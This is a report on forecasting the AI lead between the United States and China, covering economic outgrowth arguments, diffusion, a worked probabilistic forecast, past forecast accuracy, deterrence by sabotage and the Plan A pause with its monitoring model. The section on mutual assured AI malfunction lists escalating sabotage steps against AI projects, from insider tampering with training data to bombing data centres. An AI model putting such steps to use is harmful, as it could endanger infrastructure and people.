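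He argues that a fast-growing country might accept the loss because it would recover quickly. Under his formula, an economy whose output falls to a third needs 2 ÷ *g* years to recover, where *g* is its growth rate before the fall. If *g* is 300 percent a year, recovery takes eight months. At 30 percent it takes almost seven years, and at 3 percent it takes 67. The loss is therefore brief only for a country that is already growing extraordinarily fast. A government that cut off trade early in the acceleration would lose much of its country's output long before it saw any benefit.

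### Diffusion between economies

A third objection, which Davidson finds fairly convincing, is that poorer or less advanced countries can grow quickly by copying, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. In the example, the larger economy is growing at 30 percent after 30 years and the smaller one at 5 percent. If copying added 25 percentage points to the smaller economy's growth, the gap would stop widening in relative terms.

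The leader would struggle to prevent copying. Its companies would compete to sell AI services and new machines abroad, and foreign engineers could take the machines apart. AI would also be most valuable where it could direct human workers and existing factories, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI systems showing German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, so the robots would be in Germany from the start.

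Davidson also considers whether a bloc might hold back for fear of setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. He thinks a shared ideology could keep a bloc together, and that a single country's government could prevent such a split.

He concludes that a country or bloc with more than half of world output could outgrow the rest, but only if it gave up some short-term income and made a large, coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends its controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states. He is unsure whether diffusion would keep such a bloc below 90 percent of world output.

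The leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Otherwise, its growth would eventually slow as it approached the limits of technology, and other countries could catch up.

Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons also applies, because a country with a secure nuclear arsenal can deter an invasion however small its economy becomes, as North Korea does today with a tiny economy. Outgrowing a nuclear power would give a bloc enormous wealth and influence, but not necessarily control.

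### Kokotajlo's stronger claim

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks a leader would not need to make a special effort to stop its technology from spreading. He argues that people copy products at human speed, so if the leader's progress became a hundred times faster, its rivals would still need months to take a new machine apart and reproduce it. By then the machine would be obsolete, since the leader would make more than eight years of progress at the old pace each month. He also expects automated laboratories to leak less.

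He therefore believes that even a small country such as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world if it began an intelligence explosion about six months before anyone else and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Davidson answered that rivals would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying about as much as invention, since someone copying a product starts with more clues. He also expected more technology to spread through sales and publications than through spying. Kokotajlo replied that AI six months behind would be far too weak to keep up during an explosion. Davidson accepted that this was plausible and estimated that six months at that pace might amount to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly.

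They still disagreed about how quickly the leader could build physical industry. Davidson argued that once improvements in AI software levelled off, other countries would get AI that was almost as good as the leader's. If the build-up of factories and robots then took many years, those countries would have time to catch up. The leader would also need the cooperation of companies such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait for a rival to make a better offer. Kokotajlo thought that a superintelligent AI could buy such companies, hack them or hire away their suppliers.

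To reach half of the world's productive capital in six months, if the rest of the world's capital stays constant, a country that starts with 25 percent has to triple its own, doubling it about every 3.8 months. A country that starts with half a percent, roughly Israel's share of world output, has to double its capital every 24 days. Davidson estimated a doubling time of about one year for the period just after AI matches human abilities, though he later thought faster growth was more plausible after an explosion in software. With a one-year doubling time, the country that starts at 25 percent reaches only 32 percent in six months.

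Kokotajlo's claim depends on capital doubling every few months, which no economy has come close to achieving. His argument that copying could become too slow is stronger because it doesn't require such rapid growth. It suggests that a moderate lead in AI could hold back diffusion more than Davidson first assumed.

### How quickly organisations can change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. They want to find out which of these delays can be shortened, rather than assume either that AI will remove them or that nobody can.

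*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes can kill. Weapons are an obvious case, although governments may accept more risk in wartime.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of their release, while experts expect the use of self-driving vehicles to remain limited in 2030. This difference in civilian adoption suggests that a bloc could apply a lead in AI to programming and hacking much sooner than to machines that have to operate safely among people.

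AI might also speed up its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the argument that earlier technologies such as electricity are a poor guide to the pace of adoption because, unlike them, a capable AI system could install itself by rewriting old software, redesigning a factory and training its staff. This is plausible for work done on a computer, but less convincing for decisions that depend on trust, law or competing interests, such as whether a general may let an autonomous weapon choose its targets.

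The same review cites research by Jeffrey Ding, who found that in past technological revolutions the countries that gained most power were those that spread a technology widely through their economies, not necessarily those that invented it. By one measure in Stanford's AI Index, only 28 percent of Americans use AI, compared with 61 percent of people in Singapore, and the United States ranks 24th in the world. That measure covers civilians and doesn't capture how well they use AI. If Ding is right, a bloc a year behind in models could still gain more from AI than its rival by adopting it faster in its companies and armed forces.

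## Combining the estimates into a forecast

To combine the estimates, a forecaster lists the main ways the year could go, gives each a probability and works out the gap at the end of each one. With illustrative inputs, the leader will most likely end the year no further ahead than it started, and it has about a 3 percent chance of gaining a lead worth more than three years of progress at the old pace. That forecast assumes the leader was not already speeding up. If it was, the most likely gap is almost three times as large, even if the rumour is false.

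### A worked forecast

Suppose the rumour has an 11 percent chance of being true, as in the example of a single insider's report. If it is true, the leader's pace climbs steadily over the year, with a 30 percent chance of reaching ten times the old rate and a 70 percent chance of reaching three times. If it is false, the leader stays at the old pace. The follower starts seven months behind and advances at the old pace all year.

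| What happens | Probability | Gap after a year, in old-pace years | Calendar lag after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rumour is true and the pace climbs to 10 times | 11% × 30% = 3.3% | 5.1 | 9.4 months |
| The rumour is true and the pace climbs to 3 times | 11% × 70% = 7.7% | 1.6 | 8.2 months |
| The rumour is false | 89% | 0.6 | 7 months |

The median gap is 0.6 old-pace years, and it would be the same for any probability below 50 percent that the rumour is true. A forecaster who reports only the median therefore gives the same answer as someone who never heard the rumour. The mean is about 0.8, and a fifth of it comes from the unlikely tenfold case. For a government, the most useful figure is often the chance that the gap exceeds a level that would matter. Here, that chance is 11 percent for a gap above one year and 3.3 percent for a gap above three years.

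The 3.3 percent estimate is fragile because it comes from a single case. If the climb towards ten times the old pace were just as steep but began four months into the year, the gap would reach only 2.6 years, and the chance of it exceeding three years would fall to zero. A fuller forecast would include many start dates and speeds, so that a small change in one assumption could not reduce the estimated risk to zero.

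Even in the fastest case, the leader is less than ten months ahead on the calendar.

### The inputs that matter most

METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, so an unchanged pace is a doubtful assumption for 2027. Suppose instead that the leader will reach three times the old pace even without the breakthrough. The rumour, if true, then matters only if the breakthrough takes the leader to ten times the old pace. The median gap rises from 0.6 to 1.6 old-pace years and the mean from 0.8 to 1.7. In this simple model, the chance of a gap above one year rises from 11 to 100 percent, while the chance of a gap above three years stays at 3.3 percent.

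In this version, the leader makes as much progress in 2027 as it would have made in two years at the old pace, which is the low end of the likely range. If it made four years' worth, the high end, and the follower stayed at the old pace, the gap would be about 3.6 years even if the rumour were false.

The next table shows the first forecast recalculated with one input changed at a time. The range for the rumour comes from using a prior of 1 or 10 percent instead of 3 percent.

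| Input | Values tried | Median gap | Mean gap | Chance of a gap above 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rumour is true | 4% or 31% | 0.6 in both | 0.7 or 1.2 | 1.2% or 9.3% |
| Chance of a tenfold pace if it is true | 10% or 60% | 0.6 in both | 0.7 or 0.9 | 1.1% or 6.6% |
| Present lag | 3 or 11 months | 0.3 or 0.9 | 0.5 or 1.1 | 3.3% in both |
| Leader's final pace if the rumour is false | 1 or 3 times the old pace | 0.6 or 1.6 | 0.8 or 1.7 | 3.3% in both |
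| Follower's progress | The leader's path seven months later, or half the old pace | 0.6 or 1.1 | 0.8 or 1.3 | 3.3% in both |

The leader's pace without the breakthrough has the largest effect on the median and the mean, while the chance that the rumour is true has the largest effect on the risk of a very large gap. An analyst who wants to know the most likely outcome should therefore study how fast the leading laboratories are already improving, but an official preparing for the worst case would learn more by investigating the rumour. This ranking depends on the ranges in the table, and a wider range for the follower would make its progress matter more.

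### How earlier forecasts turned out

One year's outcome could not show whether 3 percent or 9 percent was the better estimate of the risk, because a large lead is unlikely under either estimate. Earlier forecasts of the gap between American and Chinese AI offer more evidence. Forecasters have been fairly good at estimating the size of the gap and poor at predicting its direction.

In May 2025, the security company Recorded Future estimated in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones and that the lag was shortening. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, gave the same range in June. Geo News reported this under the headline *China nearly on par with US in AI, Trump official warns*, which made his estimate seem to cover the whole industry. According to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*, the White House then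 explained that Sacks meant only models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. Sacks was also using the narrow gap to argue against strict regulation of American companies.

The range was reasonable. On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese model at the time of Sacks's remark was DeepSeek's 28 May update of R1, which scored 141.75. Anthropic had released a model with almost the same score, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.64), 93 days before that update. China was therefore at least about three months behind.

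Recorded Future's claim that the lag was shortening proved less accurate. Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking scored 145.26 in July, but the best Chinese models of the next five months stayed near 145, while the best American score rose from about 147 to 154. At the end of December, China's best score was still below the one OpenAI's o3 had reached eight and a half months earlier. The lag then shrank again during 2026.

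Recorded Future also expected Chinese models to beat American ones at times or in some fields, but thought China unlikely to take a lasting lead over the United States by 2030. That deadline is still more than three years away, but Chinese models have already won occasionally. NDTV reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3 had become the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard.

That result shows why a forecaster should specify in advance what would count as success. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead* predicts that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard. Kimi K3's win counts only if a ranking for coding alone is enough, because a Google model led the overall ranking in late November.

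In 2025 the AI Futures Project defended the prediction in its AI 2027 scenario that China would stay three to six months behind the United States through 2028. As of December 2026, released models are about six months apart, which is near the top of that range, or slightly above it if unreleased models count. But late-2026 estimates put the American compute advantage at about three times what the project had assumed, and China's best models still come from several competing companies rather than the scenario's single national project. Both differences should have left China further behind than the project expected. Either diffusion is stronger than it thought or compute matters less, so the accurate prediction only weakly supports the project's method.

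After AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the company AiEnsured, told NDTV that "soon there won't be a gap at all". Nobody can prove this prediction wrong, because it gives no date. But five months later, even Raschka's low estimate still put the gap at three months.

### Why a few releases make a poor trend line

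Padmanabhuni reasoned that catching up used to take ten months and now took four, but this compares the top of AISI's range for 2025 with the bottom of its range for July 2026. The midpoint fell only from 8 months to 5.5. If the estimates are about fourteen months apart, a straight line from ten to four reaches zero around April 2027, while a line through the midpoints reaches it in early 2029. Padmanabhuni also called the decline exponential, but a lag that shrinks exponentially never reaches zero.

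The Chinese scores from 2025 show how badly such a line can fail. In late July, an analyst could have drawn a line through the two latest record-setting models, the May update of R1 and Qwen3 Thinking, which were 58 days and 3.5 points apart. By 1 December, that line would have reached 153 points, almost level with the American frontier, but the model DeepSeek released that day scored 144.6. A line from the original R1 in January to Qwen3 Thinking would have reached 149.

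Errors in the scores make the slope uncertain too. Epoch's confidence intervals for the original R1 and Qwen3 Thinking are each several points wide. If R1's true score was at the top of its interval and Qwen3's was at the bottom, China gained less than one point in those six months. In the opposite case, it gained more than eleven.

Timing can bias the forecast, because people usually write about the trend just after an impressive Chinese release, when the lag is near a low point and likely to grow over the next few months. The lag also depends on both American and Chinese laboratories, so an American breakthrough, a new chip rule or a better defence against distillation can break the trend. The public record also leaves out models that companies keep to themselves. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes a panellist who thought the gap might be widening for this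 reason, even as public benchmarks made it look narrow.

A safer forecast starts from the long-run average and adjusts it only partly for the latest release. Epoch's average of seven months would have been a good forecast for 1 December 2025, when the lag was about seven and a half months, although that average partly reflects data from after July.

### Observations that should change the forecast

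Each of these observations would affect a particular input, so the forecaster can change that input and recalculate.

| Observation | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| Several American models in a row improve faster than METR's doubled pace | Raise the leader's pace, even if the rumour seems false |
| An AI system invents a training method better than the best human ones | Raise the chance of a tenfold pace |
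| An American laboratory uses its best model internally for six months before releasing it | Add the extra delay to the measured lag |
| Chinese models match American ones on private tests of hacking and long tasks | Shorten the present lag |
| Chinese companies postpone large training runs for lack of chips | Lower the follower's own research speed |
| Chinese progress slows after American companies block distillation | Lower the estimate of future diffusion |
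| China puts most of its AI chips into one project | Raise the follower's own research speed |
| Investigators confirm the theft of a leading model's weights | Cut the lag to roughly the age of that model, if the thief has the chips to use it |

Anthropic's published scenarios for 2028 also differ in two of these inputs, chips and distillation. The AI Futures Project, which has made a more specific forecast about chips, expects strict enforcement of export controls to give the United States a strong lead until 2035 or beyond, and weak enforcement to leave it a slight lead in 2027 that almost disappears by 2030. It also thinks China will be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion doesn't come until the 2030s, so a delay in automated research should shift a long-range forecast towards China.

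Recorded Future also recommends watching investment, patents and new applications. These are more useful for judging which country will gain economically from AI than for measuring the gap between the countries' best models.

A second independent report as strong as the first would raise the chance that the rumour is true from 11 to 33 percent, and the chance of a gap above three years from 3.3 to 9.9 percent. A long wait for a new best Chinese model is often weaker evidence of a slowdown than it seems. If such models arrive at random, once every hundred days on average, about 14 percent of waits will last at least 200 days even if China's underlying pace has not changed.

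### The cost of a wrong forecast

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that governments can count bombers and missiles much more easily than AI. Two governments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which is stronger, and both could enter a crisis expecting to win.

A government that overestimates its rival's lead may start a race or attack first. If the follower in the worked forecast treated the rumour as certain, it would put the chance of a gap above three years at 30 percent instead of 3.3 percent. If it then attacked, there would be an 89 percent chance that the leader had made no breakthrough. Even a peaceful overreaction can be expensive. Recorded Future compares fears about Chinese AI to the missile gap, and quotes President Lyndon Johnson, who admitted in 1967 that "We were building things we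 didn't need to build."

A 3.3 percent risk can still justify a precaution. A measure that would entirely prevent the harm from a gap above three years is worth taking if that harm is more than about 30 times the measure's cost. Better protection for power grids might pass this test, and it would be useful even if the rumour were false. A missile strike on a data centre would fail the test because it could start a nuclear war.

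A government that underestimates the lead may notice it too late. Suppose the leader's pace climbs to ten times the old rate. After three months, it has gained only about 3.4 months of progress, measured at the old pace, over where it would have been without the breakthrough. Published estimates of the present gap range from three to nine months, so outsiders could easily mistake this gain for measurement error. After four months, the gain reaches six months. If the leader releases its models two months after finishing them, outsiders will see the change clearly only after half a year. The follower then has six months left in the year to respond, and 70 percent of the leader's progress for the year is still to come.

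States that feared a rival's growing power have sometimes started preventive wars. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if its rival were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also argue that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American programme to beat China to superintelligence could provoke China into racing.

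### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call deterrence by the threat of sabotage *mutual assured AI malfunction*. A state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. The term is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

In one proposed ladder of increasingly severe actions, a rival would begin by spying on the developer's messages and devices. It could then secretly sabotage the project, for example by having an insider tamper with the training data or by making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly hack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the building. The last step would be wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

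This kind of deterrence requires good forecasts, because rivals who underestimate the project will act too late or not at all, while those who overestimate it will damage ordinary research. If a government sabotaged its rival after every rumour as credible as the one in the worked forecast, it would hit about 29 projects that were not going to open a gap above three years for every one that was. Public benchmarks are also slow to reveal an acceleration, so the government would have to rely mainly on spies.

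Training runs are unpredictable, so secret sabotage can pass for an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and his co-authors see this as an advantage, but it also means a government could mistake an ordinary fault for an attack and retaliate.

To reduce these risks, they want governments to make clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, and to build data centres far from cities. They also propose inspections, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from a consumer service. They advise against trying to make data centres invulnerable, because building underground would take three to five times as long and even rumours of such a project could frighten a rival into acting. These measures would help, but inspections depend on cooperation, which deterrence by sabotage was supposed to make less necessary.

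### Plan A

The AI Futures Project recommends cooperation from the start. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what the project thinks governments should do rather than what it expects. In it, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan's summary, the two countries make the deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

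Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the scenario, explains how each country could check on the other. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make, and trace existing chips through sales records. All these chips would go to data centres that both sides could inspect. The monitoring technology would take another one or two years to develop. The two governments would also set a limit on AI capability and raise it at the same rate.

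China's reason to sign the agreement depends partly on its own forecast of the race. The plan assumes that China shares American fears about AI and knows it is losing, so an enforced tie would improve its position. If Chinese leaders believed they were about to catch up, they would have less to gain from signing. If American leaders expected to be far ahead within a year, they might refuse a tie. An agreement is therefore easiest to reach when both governments are unsure who would win.

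The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A rough calculation supports this. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, 1.5 percent of the chips would give about 12 percent of full speed. Work that takes 18 months at full speed would take about twelve years.

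The secret project could go faster if it learned from the monitored ones. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". This would make cheating on safety harder but could also give a secret project useful ideas. The plan tries to limit this by getting more of its progress from extra compute, which is harder to copy than an algorithm.

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons the arrangement could not last indefinitely. Arms control treaties tend to collapse, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let someone train a dangerous model on equipment small enough to hide.

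Politics is the more immediate obstacle. In July, Axios cited a gridlocked Congress, an administration that had only recently begun to take AI safety seriously, and tensions with China. Semafor reported that supporters of faster development rejected the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. The plan doesn't depend on that being inevitable, though, because a substantial risk would justify some delay.

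### How a pause shortens the time to respond

A pause can become harder to enforce even if neither side cheats. In Gan's model, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but the longer the follower waits before secretly restarting its research, the more compute it has and the faster it catches up. Its catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

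The follower's own research speeds up fourfold over those two years. But its catch-up time falls by only about half, because much of its progress comes from diffusion, which in the model does not depend on compute. Without diffusion, the catch-up time would fall by almost three-quarters.

An analyst who tracked only benchmark scores would report an unchanged American lead throughout, even though the time to respond had halved. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

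Gan then asks how long both countries would want to keep the agreement. In an illustrative example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and an undetected breakout at 3.2. If inspectors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent.

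As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to search more intensively to keep that 32 percent chance. Eventually the search costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. The table shows when this happens in a planned three-year pause.

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
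| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind | It never starts |

Equal safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, so both countries will pay for more monitoring.

All these dates come well before the end of Plan A's five-year pause, but they are not predictions of how long a real treaty would last. Gan notes that there is no evidence to guide the values the example assigns to survival and strategic control. The example also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. But in the underlying model, a follower that cheats from the first month overtakes the paused leader, and the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after it restarts. Cheating would benefit the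 follower only if it could use its temporary lead, for example in a cyberattack.

In Gan's model, the catch-up time shrinks during the pause only because compute grows. If the agreement also stopped both countries from adding chips, a secret programme would be no faster in the second year than in the first. Plan A's joint control of chip production would make such a limit possible, but the limit would be expensive because companies use the same chips to serve their customers.
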